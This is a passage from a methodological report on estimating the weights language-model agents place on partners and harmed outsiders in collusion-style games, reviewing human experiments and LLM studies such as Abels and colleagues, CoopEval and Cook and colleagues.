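1. Choose the agents. Apart from the running example, these should include both benchmark agents, one with a negative ω, one that barely values its own points and one with a very high λ.
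2. Generate their answers. For each planned question, calculate the probability of acting and draw a random number between 0 and 1. The agent acts if the number is below the probability. At a probability of 0.77, for example, a draw of 0.31 means acting and a draw of 0.85 means declining. The simulated data should have the same number of questions, wordings and repetitions as the real experiment.
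3. Run the estimation code on these answers exactly as it will run on the real ones, including any rules for excluding agents.
4. Repeat the second and third steps 1,000 times for each agent, and compare the estimates with the true weights.

The comparison should cover the average error, which shows bias, and the typical size of the errors. If the intervals are 95% intervals, about 950 of the 1,000 should contain the true ω. A count below about 935 suggests that the intervals are too narrow. The researcher should also record how often the answers varied too little to give a finite estimate.

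In the running example, if the agent answers each question in the 30-choice grid ten times, the simulated standard errors should be close to the theoretical values of about 0.02 for ω and 0.08 for α. Much larger errors would suggest a mistake in the code. With only one answer per question, the same formula gives 0.08 and 0.26, but the simulation is a better guide in that case because the coefficient on own gain would be only about two standard errors from zero.

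Bruhin and colleagues ran such simulations for their own experiment. With one simulated person answering all 117 questions, the estimates were nearly unbiased, but the estimate of a weight of 0.5 was typically off by about 0.15. With 20 identical people, the typical error was about 0.03. They also simulated a population that was half selfish, and the mixture model reliably found the selfish group. This makes it less likely that their method is the reason they found no selfish students.

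The next step is to simulate agents that violate the model's assumptions. Bruhin and colleagues let each random error depend strongly on the error in the previous choice. When they simulated one person with a true weight of 0.5, the average estimate was about −1.2. With 160 people, the estimate was again nearly unbiased, but the estimated precision was only about 60% of the true value. A language model's errors could depend on earlier ones in this way if it answers all 30 questions in one conversation, but not if each question is asked in a separate conversation.

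They also generated choices from a utility function in which people dislike lopsided divisions, then fitted their linear model. In one version, the model estimated a true weight of 0.25 on a poorer person as about 0.35. The error was the same with 1, 20 or 160 people, so collecting more data would not have helped. A researcher estimating an outsider weight can run a similar test by simulating agents with a fixed cost of causing harm, a penalty that grows with the square root of the harm, a lapse rate of 5% or different weights under different cover stories. If the linear model gives a precise but wrong estimate of ω for a rule-following agent, the researcher needs to include the fixed cost in the model and ask more questions with harms close to zero.

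Some failures occur only because the experiment is too small, and adding wordings or questions near the expected switching points will fix them. Other failures, such as an unstable ω for the agent that barely values its own points, will remain no matter how many questions the researcher adds. Before testing any real agent, the researcher can then decide to use a different normalization or to report a bracket.

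## Estimating weights when the partner also acts

In the choices described so far, the agent decides alone for the whole coalition, but collusion usually requires decisions from at least two members. A seller deciding whether to keep its price high has to guess whether its competitor will do the same, and that guess can affect its choice as much as any concern for the buyers. A researcher who sees only the choice may mistake the effect of the guess for concern about the buyers, or the reverse.

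### How the belief enters the estimate

Zhurakhovska's (2014) doctoral thesis, *Impartial Decision Makers and other Third Parties in Moral and Social Dilemmas*, describes a prisoner's dilemma with an outsider that she designed with Christoph Engel. Two players choose at the same time whether to cooperate or defect, with payoffs in euros.

| Agent | Partner | Agent's payoff | Partner's payoff | Outsider's payoff |
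|---|---|---|---|---|
| cooperates | cooperates | 5 | 5 | −h |
| cooperates | defects | 0 | 10 | −h |
| defects | cooperates | 10 | 0 | −h |
| defects | defects | 2.45 | 2.45 | 0 |

The game imitates a market with two sellers. If both keep the monopoly price, they share the profit. If one undercuts the other by a cent, the cheaper seller takes the whole profit, and the buyers still pay almost the monopoly price. The buyers avoid the harm from high prices only if both sellers compete.

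Let q be the probability, in the agent's view, that its partner will cooperate. If the partner does cooperate, then cooperating rather than defecting costs the agent 5 and gives the partner 5, while the outsider loses h either way. If the partner defects, cooperating costs the agent 2.45, gives the partner 7.55 and takes h from the outsider. The expected change in utility from cooperating is therefore

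Δ = q(5α − 5) + (1 − q)(7.55α − 2.45 − ωh)

The outsider weight ω matters only if the partner does not cooperate, which has probability 1 − q. If the agent is certain that its partner will cooperate, its own choice adds no harm, so it has no reason to consider the outsider, however much it cares about them.

With α = 1, the formula simplifies to (1 − q)(5.10 − ωh). The total-welfare maximizer stops cooperating when the harm reaches 5.10, and the coalition-payoff maximizer never stops. If q is below 1, the belief q affects how strongly each prefers one option but not which option it prefers. If q is 1, both are indifferent.

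For other agents, the belief q can reverse the choice. With the running example's weights, α = 0.8 and ω = 0.3, cooperating changes the agent's utility by −q + (1 − q)(3.59 − 0.3h). At a harm of h = 3, this change is 0.85 if q is 0.5, so the agent cooperates. If q is 0.8, the change is −0.26, so the agent defects with the same weights.

The table shows how much a wrong assumption about the belief can distort an estimate. The researcher in the last column knows that α is 0.8 but assumes that q is 0.5.

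| Agent's actual belief q | Harm at which it stops cooperating | ω the researcher calculates |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.0 | 0.22 |
| 0.2 | 11.1 | 0.23 |
| 0.5 | 8.6 | 0.30 |
| 0.7 | 4.2 | 0.62 |
| 0.8 | defects even without harm | none |

The differences in utility are also small. If the choice precision λ is 0.2 per euro, the agent cooperates 54% of the time at q = 0.5 and 49% at q = 0.8. Telling these two rates apart would take thousands of answers. If every payoff is multiplied by ten and λ stays the same, the rates become 84% and 37%.

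The agent in the running example cooperates less the more it expects its partner to cooperate. Cooperating with a defector lowers the agent's payoff by 2.45 and raises the partner's by 7.55, which is worthwhile for an agent that gives its partner a weight of 0.8. Cooperating with a cooperator lowers the agent's payoff by 5 and raises the partner's by 5, which isn't worthwhile at any weight below 1. Many people, by contrast, cooperate more when they expect their partner to cooperate.

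### When only joint cooperation causes harm

Some harms require both partners. A strike by one union member may inconvenience nobody, for example. If the outsider loses h only when both players cooperate, the formula becomes

Δ = q(5α − 5 − ωh) + (1 − q)(7.55α − 2.45)

Now ω matters with probability q, and even the total-welfare maximizer's switching point depends on its belief. It stops at a harm of 20.40 if q is 0.2, at 5.10 if q is 0.5 and at about 1.28 if q is 0.8.

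Having the same agent play both games can in principle identify the agent's belief q. In a logit model, the coefficient on harm is −λω(1 − q) in the original game and −λωq in this one. If the two coefficients are −0.018 and −0.042, their sum, −λω, is −0.06, and q is 0.042/0.06, or 0.7. This calculation assumes that the agent holds the same belief in both games, which is doubtful because the consequences for the partner also differ between them.

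A simpler solution is to have each player's cooperation harm the outsider separately, as in the modified prisoner's dilemma described earlier. The agent's cooperation then does the outsider the same amount of harm whatever the partner does.

### What people do when cooperation harms an outsider

Engel and Zhurakhovska reported conflicting results in different versions of their paper. In the February 2012 version, they tested harms from 0.30 to 9.30 euros and found no significant effect at any level. In the abstract of *Conditional cooperation with negative externalities* (2014), they state that harm to outsiders significantly reduces conditional cooperation, meaning cooperation by people who are willing to cooperate if they expect the other player to. The August 2014 revision of the discussion paper has the same abstract.

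The main change that Zhurakhovska's thesis documents is a new experiment, run in Bonn in February 2014, two years after the null result. It had 258 participants, 70 of them outsiders. In the main game, each pair faced either no outsider or a single level of harm. Afterwards, the pairs with outsiders re-formed and played the game in which only joint cooperation causes harm. The table gives the share of active players who cooperated.

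| Harm to the outsider | One cooperator is enough to cause it | Both must cooperate to cause it |
|---|---|---|
| No outsider | 50% | |
| 0.30 | 35% | 21% |
| 2.10 | 20% | 23% |
| 4.80 | 13% | 4% |

In the main game, the drop from 50% is significant at 2.10 and 4.80 but not at 0.30. The estimated sizes of these drops are rough because each level had at most 48 active players. The 95% interval for the drop at 4.80 runs from about 20 to 55 percentage points. The new data are better evidence than the change in the abstract alone, but they don't explain why the earlier data showed nothing.

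To separate concern for the outsider from pessimism about the partner, the experimenters asked players after each game how many active players in their session had cooperated. An exact answer earned 2 euros, and one within two of the true number earned 1 euro. Controlling for this belief in the regression shrinks the drop from 30 to 21 points at a harm of 2.10, and from 38 to 32 points at 4.80, so most of the effect does not seem to come from pessimism. But the correction is approximate, because people may assume that others choose as they do, or adjust their stated belief to justify a choice they already made.

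The predicted rate of cooperation rose by 97 percentage points when people expected everyone to cooperate rather than no one. This is hard to explain with constant weights, because in the game without harm, someone who cooperates only with cooperators would need an α above 1 when the partner cooperates and below 0.32 when the partner defects. A researcher who finds the same pattern in a language model should add a term for reciprocity before interpreting α or ω.

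Concern for total welfare also cannot explain the drop. All three harms are below 5.10, so a total-welfare maximizer and a coalition-payoff maximizer would both cooperate at each of them. The 2014 payoffs therefore cannot distinguish these two benchmark agents. An agent with α = 0.8 and ω = 1 would defect at 4.80 whatever it believed, but such an agent cares more about the outsider than about its partner.

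In their abstract, Engel and Zhurakhovska attribute the effect to guilt aversion, after ruling out inequity aversion, reciprocity and a preference for efficiency. They describe the guilt as strongest when the players raise their own payoffs at the outsider's expense. The results in the last column fit this account. Suppose players facing a harm of 4.80 expected about 13% of others to cooperate. A player's own cooperation would then add 4.20 to the outsider's expected loss in the main game, but only about 0.60 in the other game. The weighted sum therefore predicts more cooperation in the other game, but cooperation there was lower.

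Zhurakhovska warns that these players had already played the main game, so the order of the games may have affected their choices. A researcher testing a language model can avoid this by putting the two games in separate conversations. *Gender and Cooperation in the Presence of Negative Externalities* (2022) gives some further support for the guilt explanation. In its game, mutual cooperation could harm a passive third party. This possible harm mainly reduced cooperation among guilt-averse women, and without it women and men cooperated about equally.

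### Repeated play can raise the partner weight

In a repeated game, harm to outsiders can have the opposite effect. In *Conspiracy Against the Public*, 120 students in Stavanger, Norway, played a prisoner's dilemma that had a 75% chance of continuing after each round. When a game ended, they began again with a new partner, at least 31 times in all. Each player got 40 points if both cooperated and 25 if both defected. If only one defected, the defector got 50 and the cooperator 12. For half of the students, each defection also sent 25 points to a student organization, so cooperating deprived it of money.

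In the first round, 35% of these students cooperated, compared with 55% of those whose choices affected no outsider. Over all rounds, however, the cooperation rate was higher with the outsider (48%) than without (37%). With controls, the gap was 14 percentage points, and cooperation also lasted longer when it harmed the outsider. The study's standard errors allow for correlation only between answers from the same student. But students met one another repeatedly within sessions, and each version had only three sessions, so the evidence is weaker than the reported significance suggests.

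The proposed explanation is a theory by Malmendier and Schmidt in which α varies. People who know that cooperation hurts the public expect less of it, so when a partner exceeds their expectations by cooperating anyway, they give that partner more weight in their utility. Suppose a student with ω = 0.3 and q = 0.5 treats a round in isolation. Cooperating changes the student's utility by 26.5α − 11.5 − 25ω, which is −3.1 if α is 0.6 and +2.2 if α rises to 0.8. A researcher who kept α at 0.6 could explain the later cooperation only with an ω below 0.18, and would wrongly conclude that the student had come to care less about the organization.

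One-shot games are a much better basis for estimating ω, because repeated play also gives selfish players a reason to cooperate. Alternatively, a researcher can compare play with a one-sided choice that has similar payoffs. The Stavanger students also chose between 40 points for themselves and an even split of 50 points with the organization. Under the weighted sum, only someone with an ω above 0.6 prefers the split.

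### Who the outsiders are, and who is choosing

The outsider weight can also depend on how close the outsider is. Delaney and Jacobson (2013), in *Those Outsiders*, had groups of four divide tokens between a private account and a common fund for eight rounds. A token was worth 2 cents in the private account. In the fund it paid 1 cent to each member and took 3 cents from each of two outsiders. Contributing it therefore changes a member's utility by

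−1 + 3α − 6ω

Here a member's belief about how much others will contribute doesn't affect its choice, because each token has the same effect whatever they contribute. The belief could matter if the member reciprocates. A member that maximizes the coalition's payoff contributes everything, while one that maximizes total welfare contributes nothing. A purely selfish member also contributes nothing, so the researcher needs a version without outsiders to distinguish it from the total-welfare maximizer.

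People contributed 47% of their tokens when there were no outsiders, 43% when the outsiders were in another room, and 25% when the outsiders were in the same room. The drop from 47% to 43% was not significant. These results don't establish that contact raises ω. The outsiders in the same room were members of other groups, and nobody knew until the end whether they were an outsider themselves, so some people may have been thinking about their own losses. The difference between the two kinds of outsider also stops being significant if the analysis includes only the first set of rounds each person played.

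Differences between the people choosing can hide an effect entirely. Van der Iest, Dijkstra and Stokman (2011), in *Not ‘Just the two of us’*, gave each of 176 students one of four prisoner's dilemmas that differed only in what a third party received. The cooperation rate was 30% with no third party, 39% with one whose payoff never changed, 18% with one who gained from defection and 29% with one who gained from cooperation. None of the three rates with a third party differed significantly from the rate without one, although the 39% and the 18% differed from each other.

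A second experiment in the same study also measured people's general attitude to others' payoffs. Prosocial people cooperated more when cooperating helped the third party, but they did not defect more when defecting helped it. Competitive people showed the opposite pattern. A constant ω predicts a response in both directions, because the third party's stakes were similar in both games. Cooperating cost it 2 or 3 dollars in one game and earned it 2 or 3 dollars in the other. A researcher who pooled everyone's choices or tested only one direction would have missed this asymmetry.

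### Removing the belief from the choice

The cleanest remedy is to tell the agent what its partner will do. In Engel and Zhurakhovska's game, telling it that the partner will defect sets q to 0 and reduces the expression to 7.55α − 2.45 − ωh. If it is told that the partner will cooperate, the expression becomes 5α − 5, which depends only on α. The agent in the running example switches at a harm of 12 when its partner is sure to defect, so testing harms only up to 9.30 would miss the switching point.

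For this to be honest, the partner must either be a program with a fixed script or have already moved. Abels and colleagues, for example, paired language models with scripted partners. A program can also cooperate with a stated probability, which lets the researcher set q to 0.2, 0.5 or any other value. Either kind of partner may change α, though. An agent may put less weight on a partner that it knows has defected, and less on a simple script than on another AI agent.

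With conditional choices, which economists call the strategy method, the agent states what it would do if its partner cooperated and what it would do if its partner defected. The software then applies whichever answer matches the partner's actual move. Each question therefore gives two choices that don't depend on what the agent expects its partner to do, and comparing them shows directly whether the agent's cooperation depends on its partner's. However, the agent's answers are hypothetical, and it may react differently to a partner that has actually defected.

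A change to the rules also works. Suppose the joint action takes effect only if both players agree, in which case they get 5 each and the outsider loses h. Otherwise both get 2.45 and nobody loses anything. The agent's vote then matters only if the partner agrees, and voting for the action changes its expected utility by

q(2.55 + 2.55α − ωh)

The belief q multiplies the whole expression, so it affects how reliably the agent picks the better option but not the switching point. The agent in the running example switches at a harm of 15.3 for any q above zero. If q is the same at every harm, the logit model absorbs it into the estimated precision. But an agent will probably expect its partner to refuse very harmful deals, so its own votes on those deals would be noisier because they would rarely change the outcome.

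### Estimating the belief together with the weights

Sometimes the researcher wants to study the original game, because the uncertainty about the partner is part of what makes collusion difficult. The researcher can then ask the agent for its q and replace each payoff change in the logit model with its expected value:

- own payoff: −2.45 − 2.55q
- partner's payoff: 7.55 − 2.55q
- outsider's loss: (1 − q)h

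The ratios of the three coefficients give α and ω as before. But if q is 0.5 in every choice, the expected changes in the two members' payoffs are always −3.725 and 6.275, and the researcher cannot separate α from λ, however much data there is. The researcher has to vary the members' payoffs as well as the harm.

Stated beliefs introduce errors of their own. A language model may report a probability of 0.5 only to express uncertainty, and then act as if defection were certain. Asking for the belief before the choice may change the choice, while asking afterwards may produce a belief that justifies it. Randomizing the order shows whether it matters. A researcher can instead use the partner model's actual cooperation rate, which assumes that the agent predicts its partner well.

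Equilibrium models go further and require players' beliefs about their partners to match the behavior that the estimated weights imply. Suppose both players have the weights of the running example, the harm is 3, and λ is 2 per euro (equivalent to 0.2 after multiplying the payoffs by ten). Players who expect their partner to cooperate about 65% of the time then cooperate at that same rate, and no other belief matches the behavior it produces. This assumption lets researchers estimate the weights without asking anyone about beliefs, but agents who play the game only once have no chance to learn the correct rate.

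Even a correct belief doesn't guarantee a correct ω, because people may cooperate on principle. In *Estimating Social Preferences and Kantian Morality in Strategic Interactions*, Van Leeuwen and Alger (2024) estimated people's social preferences from their choices in social dilemmas, with a separate term for Kantian morality. A Kantian in this sense evaluates an action by what would happen if everyone in the same position chose it.

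Applied to Engel and Zhurakhovska's game, this reasoning compares joint cooperation with joint defection, so the change in utility is 2.55 + 2.55α − ωh. One way to include it in the weighted sum is

(1 − m)Δ + m(2.55 + 2.55α − ωh)

where m is the weight on the Kantian comparison. If the agent in the running example has m = 0.5 and q = 0.5, it stops cooperating at a harm of about 13.1 instead of 8.6. A researcher who left out m would calculate an ω of 0.20 and underestimate the agent's concern for the outsider.

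Telling the agent that its partner will cooperate helps to detect this. The agent's choice then adds no harm, so under the plain weighted sum the size of the harm can't affect that choice. But with m = 0.5, the same agent cooperates up to a harm of 12 and defects above it. Guilt about taking part in a harmful deal could produce a similar response, so the test can reject the weighted sum without establishing the Kantian explanation.

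The distinction matters for people. Van Leeuwen and Alger found that two or three types described their participants well. Every type combined a Kantian concern with an aversion to being ahead, being behind, or both. In an earlier draft, van Leeuwen and Alger (2021) described just two types, one averse to inequality and one spiteful, so the labels depend somewhat on the analysis. Researchers have since given the same games to GPT-4o.

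A language model that plays against a copy of itself may make the Kantian comparison without any moral concern. If it expects the copy to make the same choice, it only has to compare joint cooperation with joint defection. A single q can't represent this belief, because the probability that the partner cooperates depends on the agent's own choice. The researcher can test whether this belief affects the model's choices by varying whether the prompt describes the partner as the same model, a different model or a person.

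### Models that always defect

All these methods require choices that change with the harm, and language models' choices may rarely do so. *CoopEval* tested Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2, GPT-4o, Qwen3-30B and two configurations of Gemini 3 Flash in four one-shot dilemmas without an outsider. All except GPT-4o defected consistently, in most cases 100% of the time, whether or not they reasoned before answering.

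In Engel and Zhurakhovska's game, an agent with α = 0 defects however large the harm to the outsider, whether its ω is 0 or 1. If a model already defects in a game without an outsider, we therefore can't learn its ω by adding one. Its defection does not show that it protects outsiders, or that it would refuse to collude if collusion were in its own interest.

The benchmark also instructed every model to maximize its own points. In the prisoner's dilemma and the public goods game, defecting earns a player the most points whatever the other players do. In the other two games, a player reaches the same conclusion by reasoning about what the other player will do. The results are therefore weak evidence about the weights these models would show if the prompt gave only the payoffs. An experiment on outsider weights should omit the instruction or test it as a separate condition.

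GPT-4o cooperated about half the time in three of the games, but its choices may be no easier to interpret. In some cases it identified one action as better whatever the other player did, then picked at random to remain unpredictable. In a logit model, a 50% cooperation rate would imply that GPT-4o was nearly indifferent between the two options, even when it was randomizing as a strategy.

A researcher can get more informative choices by changing the payoffs. If cooperation benefits the outsider, even an agent with α = 0 has a switching point. Facing a partner that is sure to defect, it gives up 2.45 by cooperating, so with ω = 0.3 it starts to cooperate once the outsider gains more than about 8.2. A researcher can also make cooperation profitable for the agent, for example through binding agreements. When models in *CoopEval* could propose and vote on contracts for payments between players,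 average payoffs rose to 80% of the way from universal defection to full cooperation. If such a contract also harmed an outsider, a researcher could increase the harm to find the point at which the models stop signing.

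## Weights estimated so far for language models

No published study appears to have estimated separate weights on a partner and an outsider for an AI agent. Wang and colleagues and *Why LLM Agents Favor Their Group* report experiments with an insider and an outsider, but they measured how far allocations leaned towards the insider, and that measure can't be converted into α and ω. Other studies fit utility functions to language models' choices in games with only one other party. Abels and colleagues come nearest to estimating an outsider weight, because their utility function also includes an environmental outcome that cooperation between the two players can damage.

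### Two players and an environment

Abels and colleagues tested three open-weight models, meaning models whose parameters anyone can download: Gemma 4 31B, Muse Glimmer 30B and Qwen 3.8 27B. Apart from a scaling constant, their utility function is

U = M·[(1 − a)·x + a·y] − Q·|x − y| + V·e

where x is the agent's total payoff, y is its partner's and e is the environmental outcome. M is the weight on material payoffs, and the altruism share a divides it between the agent and its partner. Q is the weight on the gap between the two payoffs, and a negative Q means that the agent likes inequality. V is the weight on the environment. M, V and the size of Q add up to 1.

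If Q is zero, the partner weight is α = a/(1 − a), so an altruism share of a = 0.5 gives α = 1. The environmental weight per point of the agent's own payoff is V/(M(1 − a)). If we treat the environment as the outsider, the running example has a = 0.44, M = 0.86 and V = 0.14.

The models played three games, each with a scripted partner. In every round, both players received 10 tokens and chose a number from 0 to 10.

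- In the public goods game, the number is a contribution. Each token contributed returns less than one token to the contributor and something to the partner, and the two returns add up to more than one. Contributions help the environment in some scenarios and harm it in others.
- In the collective-risk dilemma, the players can lose part of what they kept if their joint contribution is below a threshold. Contributing helps the environment.
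- In the common-pool resource dilemma, the number is the effort a player puts into extracting a shared resource. Extraction earns tokens but depletes the stock, and the environmental outcome is the change in the stock.

The harmful version of the public goods game has almost the structure needed to estimate an outsider weight. Suppose each contributed token returns 0.6 to the agent and 0.8 to its partner. The agent then loses 0.4 per token and its partner gains 0.8, so the group gains 0.4. For a one-round game with these returns, the experiment's scaling rule sets the environmental harm at 0, 0.3, 0.6 or 1.2 units per token. The table shows how contributing one token changes the utility of three agents, where ω is the weight on the environment.

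| Harm per token | Harm ratio | α = 0.8, ω = 0.3 | α = 1, ω = 1 | α = 0, ω = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.24 | 0.40 | −0.40 |
| 0.3 | 0.75 | 0.15 | 0.10 | −0.49 |
| 0.6 | 1.5 | 0.06 | −0.20 | −0.58 |
| 1.2 | 3 | −0.12 | −0.80 | −0.76 |

The first two agents stop contributing at different levels of harm, so their choices can be used to estimate ω. The third never contributes, so its choices are informative only in scenarios where contributing helps the environment. With the payoffs above, it would contribute to gain 1.2 environmental units only if ω were above one third. In other scenarios the agent gives up much less by contributing, as little as 0.025 tokens, so these can be used to detect smaller weights.

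The researchers drew 500 scenarios at random for each game. For each model and set of instructions, they ran 100 of these ten times and the other 400 once. The scenarios lasted one to five rounds and varied in the players' starting wealth, the returns, the environmental stakes and the partner's rule. The prompt included that rule, so there was little need to guess what the agent expected its partner to do. The fitted model also allowed for short-sighted play, because an agent that ignores later rounds can look selfish when its partner would have rewarded cooperation.

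### Choice tasks and games give different partner weights

The same three models also took fifteen tests, ten of them established in research on people. The tests contain 220 one-sided choices. In some, the model divides tokens between itself and a passive recipient, and in others it gives up tokens for an environmental cause, such as a donation to a non-profit organization or the cancellation of EU emission permits. Abels and colleagues fitted the utility function above to these choices too.

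Without instructions about what to value, the models appeared to have different preferences in the choice tasks and the games. In the choice tasks, all three models had an altruism share of about 0.5, which means they weighted the recipient's payoff about the same as their own. In all three games, their altruism share was close to zero. The environmental weight also fell, from high in the choice tasks to close to zero in the resource dilemma for all three models and in the public goods game for Muse and Qwen. The weight on inequality was near zero in all the tasks and games.

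The difference in α is large enough to change predictions about collusion. If each member gains 10 and ω is 0.3, an agent with α = 1 accepts harms of up to 67, while an agent with α = 0 accepts harms only up to 33. A researcher who took α from choice tasks and used it to estimate ω from a game would get twice the correct value.

Weak planning doesn't explain the gap, because it also appears in the final round of each game, when there is nothing left to plan for. The researchers used the weights from the choice tasks to predict play in that round, and all three models earned more for themselves than predicted in all three games. In the public goods game, Muse and Qwen kept much more than predicted and their partners got much less.

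Several differences between the two settings could explain the gap. The recipient in a choice task does nothing, whereas the partner in a game follows a rule stated in the prompt, and a model may give less weight to a scripted partner's payoff. The environmental outcome is a donation or a permit in one setting and abstract units in the other. A model may also respond to a familiar test of generosity with the answer it has learned to associate with such tests. Abels and colleagues used only one description of each game, so their experiment can't show how much of the gap comes from wording.

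Partners did fairly well in the collective-risk and resource dilemmas, even though the estimated altruism share was near zero. In those games, a selfish player often has reason to prevent a collective loss or avoid overcrowding the resource, which also benefits the partner.

### How well the method recovered instructed weights

Abels and colleagues also checked parameter recovery using language models instructed what to value, rather than simulated agents. They wrote 24 personas, each a short, plain description of what the agent should value. For example, one persona cares only about its own payoff, and another cares equally about both players' payoffs and the environment. Each of 23 personas has a set of target weights, which the model never sees. The remaining persona cares about nothing, so it has no target weights.

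The correlation between target and estimated weights was 0.92 in the collective-risk dilemma, 0.89 in the public goods game, 0.87 in the resource dilemma and 0.83 in the choice tasks. These correlations are high, but the correlation would be exactly 1 even if every estimate were half its target. The averages in the next table are more useful for judging whether a particular weight is right.

| Instructed weight | Average estimate in the games | Average estimate in the choice tasks |
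|---|---|---|
| Altruism share 0 | 0.05 | 0.01 |
| Altruism share 1 | 0.93 | 0.96 |
| Environment 0 | 0.03 | 0.21 |
| Environment 1 | 0.88 (public goods), 0.99 (collective risk), 0.42 (resource) | 0.95 |
| Material payoffs 1/3 | 0.47 | 0.29 |
| Material payoffs 1/2 | 0.48 | 0.35 |
| Material payoffs 1 | 0.98 | 0.63 |

The method clearly distinguishes a persona that cares only about itself from one that cares only about its partner, but it does much less well with weights in between. In the games, personas with target material weights of 1/3 and 1/2 got nearly the same average estimate, although these averages combine personas that also differ in other ways. The running example has an environmental weight of 0.14, well below the smallest positive target of 1/3, so the experiment gives no direct evidence that the method could distinguish such an agent from one that ignores the environment.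 In the choice tasks, personas that were supposed to ignore the environment got an estimated environmental weight of 0.21.

The purely environmental persona shows how much an estimate can depend on the game. Its environmental weight should be 1. The estimate was 0.99 in the collective-risk dilemma but only 0.42 in the resource dilemma. Part of the reason may be that effort in the resource dilemma sometimes does no harm to the environment. If the stock is full and regrows by 10 units each round, the players can extract up to 10 units without reducing it. After a collapse, the stock stays at zero whatever they do. A purely environmental agent is indifferent in these cases. If it takes the tokens, the fitted model may treat this as concern for its own payoff.

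The language models may also not have followed their instructions exactly. To test this, the researchers compared two versions of the fitted model on held-back scenarios. One fixed the preferences at the persona's targets and estimated only the noise and planning parameters. The other also estimated the preferences, and it predicted the held-back choices better in every game, so sampling error alone doesn't explain the departures from the targets. They could still come from a utility function that omits something the language models respond to. Running the same estimation on simulated agents would help distinguish a failure to follow instructions from a failure of the method.

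### Predicting one game from another

Abels and colleagues fitted preferences, noise and planning parameters in one game and used them unchanged to predict behavior in another. Their benchmark was an agent that follows the persona's target weights and almost always picks the best action.

The transferred model usually predicted the chosen action at least as accurately as this benchmark, without any information about the persona's instructions. The exceptions were predictions of Qwen's play in the resource dilemma and predictions of Muse's play in the public goods game from its play in the resource dilemma, which were modestly less accurate. The collective-risk dilemma was the best source of predictions for the other two games. Predictions of the overall results, such as how much the partner or the environment gained, were less reliable. When made from the resource dilemma for the public goods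 game, they were worse than the benchmark for every model.

The transferred model also gave higher probabilities than the benchmark did to the actions the models took. This result is weaker than it sounds, because the benchmark almost never makes a mistake and so gives a tiny probability to any action it ranks second best. The comparison also averages over the 23 personas with targets, many of which have extreme priorities. It is easier to predict that an agent told to care only about the environment will protect it in another game than to predict what an agent with no instructions and an ω between 0 and 0.3 will do.

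### Why the environmental weight is not an outsider weight

In terms of the payoffs, the environment resembles an outsider because it makes no move, can lose when the two players cooperate, and never adds to either player's earnings. But the weight a model puts on the environment could differ a lot from the weight it puts on a person or another agent.

A weight on the environment is harder to interpret than a weight on an outsider, partly because of the units. An outsider's loss can be measured in the same points as the agent's gain, so ω = 1 means that the agent counts the outsider's losses like its own. Environmental units have no natural exchange rate with tokens. The researchers scaled them so that, at the standard stakes, the best and worst possible environmental outcomes were as far apart as the best and worst possible earnings. This is a sensible convention, but an environmental weight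 equal to the agent's weight on its own payoff doesn't mean that the agent counts anyone else's losses like its own.

Language models' training data also includes a great deal of text about protecting the environment, so they may treat it as a cause to support, and may not treat an anonymous third player or a rival company the same way. The high environmental weights in the choice tasks fit this explanation but don't establish it.

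The utility function also doesn't allow V to be negative, so an agent that would give up some of its payoff to harm the environment gets an estimate near zero or looks noisy. This restriction is reasonable for an environmental outcome, but if the outcome were a payoff to outsiders, it would hide spite, which some people clearly show.

We need to convert the reported weights before comparing them with ω. In the running example, dividing V by M gives 0.17, which is too low because M includes the weight on the partner's payoff. Dividing V by M(1 − a) gives the correct figure of 0.3. The two calculations agree only for agents with an altruism share of zero.

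The experiment could measure an outsider weight with a modest change. If a third player who makes no choices lost tokens whenever the other two contributed, the harmful public goods game would provide evidence about both α and ω. The prompts would need to state the third player's total payoff, and the researchers would need to decide whether to include it in the inequality term.

### Inequality aversion in the dictator game

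Cook and colleagues used a version of the dictator game to estimate how much ten open-weight language models dislike unequal outcomes. Player A offers player B a share of a pot, which B can accept or reject. If B rejects the offer, A gets the whole pot, so A has no selfish reason to offer anything. Most models still offered close to half. Gemma 3 always offered nothing, and Llama 4 Maverick usually offered very little. The size of the pot made almost no difference.

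The model's role in the prompt could make a large difference, even though the payoffs stayed the same. In the regression estimates, Llama 4 Scout recommended offering about 1% when the prompt asked it to advise player A, but offered about 45% when it played A itself. For Mistral Small 3.1, the figures were 1% as an adviser, 16% when the prompt addressed it directly as a player, and 44% when the prompt described the game in the third person and then asked it to take A's role.

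Cook and colleagues fitted Fehr and Schmidt's function for two people, which has parameters for aversion to being ahead (β) and aversion to being behind (η). β was between about 1.5 and 3.7 for eight of the nine models they could estimate, and 0.17 for the ninth, Maverick. Gemma 3 has no estimate because its offers never varied. The human averages they cite for the two kinds of aversion are both below 0.5, and they conclude that most of the models are more averse to inequality than people are.

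The direction of this comparison is more certain than its size. When A offers less than half, its utility is (1 − p) − β(1 − 2p), which rises with p if β is above 0.5. A model that usually offers about half therefore has a β above 0.5 if the utility function is right. We can't tell from the offers how far above 0.5 it is, because their probabilities depend on only two quantities, which aren't enough to determine the three parameters β, η and the noise. These quantities are (2β − 1) divided by the noise, for offers below half, and (1 + 2η) divided by the noise, for offers above half. Mistral Small 3.1's estimates are 1.53 for β, 2.09 for η and 0.29 for the noise, but values of 0.85, 0.38 and 0.10 predict almost exactly the same offers.

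A β above 1 would also imply strange behavior. An agent with β = 1.53 would, when ahead, rather destroy one of its own points than keep it, because narrowing the gap would be worth more to it than the point. Giving the agent a few chances to throw away its own points would test this. Varying how much the recipient gains for each point the agent gives up would separate β from the noise, just as varying the harm ratio does for ω.

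Some of the models may also have misunderstood the game. Phi 4 justified an offer of 40% by noting that people commonly accept offers of 40–50%, and Gemma 3 justified a minimal offer by predicting that the other player would accept something rather than nothing. Both reasons apply to the ultimatum game, where a rejection leaves both players with nothing. An offer that a model makes to avoid rejection is not evidence that it cares about the recipient.

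Cook and colleagues also tried to shift the preferences in three ways. Presenting the decision as a currency exchange, without the social context of sharing, moved models towards keeping more. Control vectors, which push a model's output towards or away from a concept by directly changing its internal representations as it processes the prompt, did the same. Telling the model to answer as a particular person had less effect. An estimate of β from such a game therefore depends on the prompt as well as the model, and the same is probably true of ω.

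None of these estimates gives a partner weight or an outsider weight, because B is the only other party and belongs to no group. If β is 0.6, a point for a poorer B is worth 0.6/0.4, or 1.5, of the model's own points. We can't tell whether the same weight would apply to a partner who shares the model's gains, to an outsider who loses points because of them, or to both.

### GPT-4o in games with a second player

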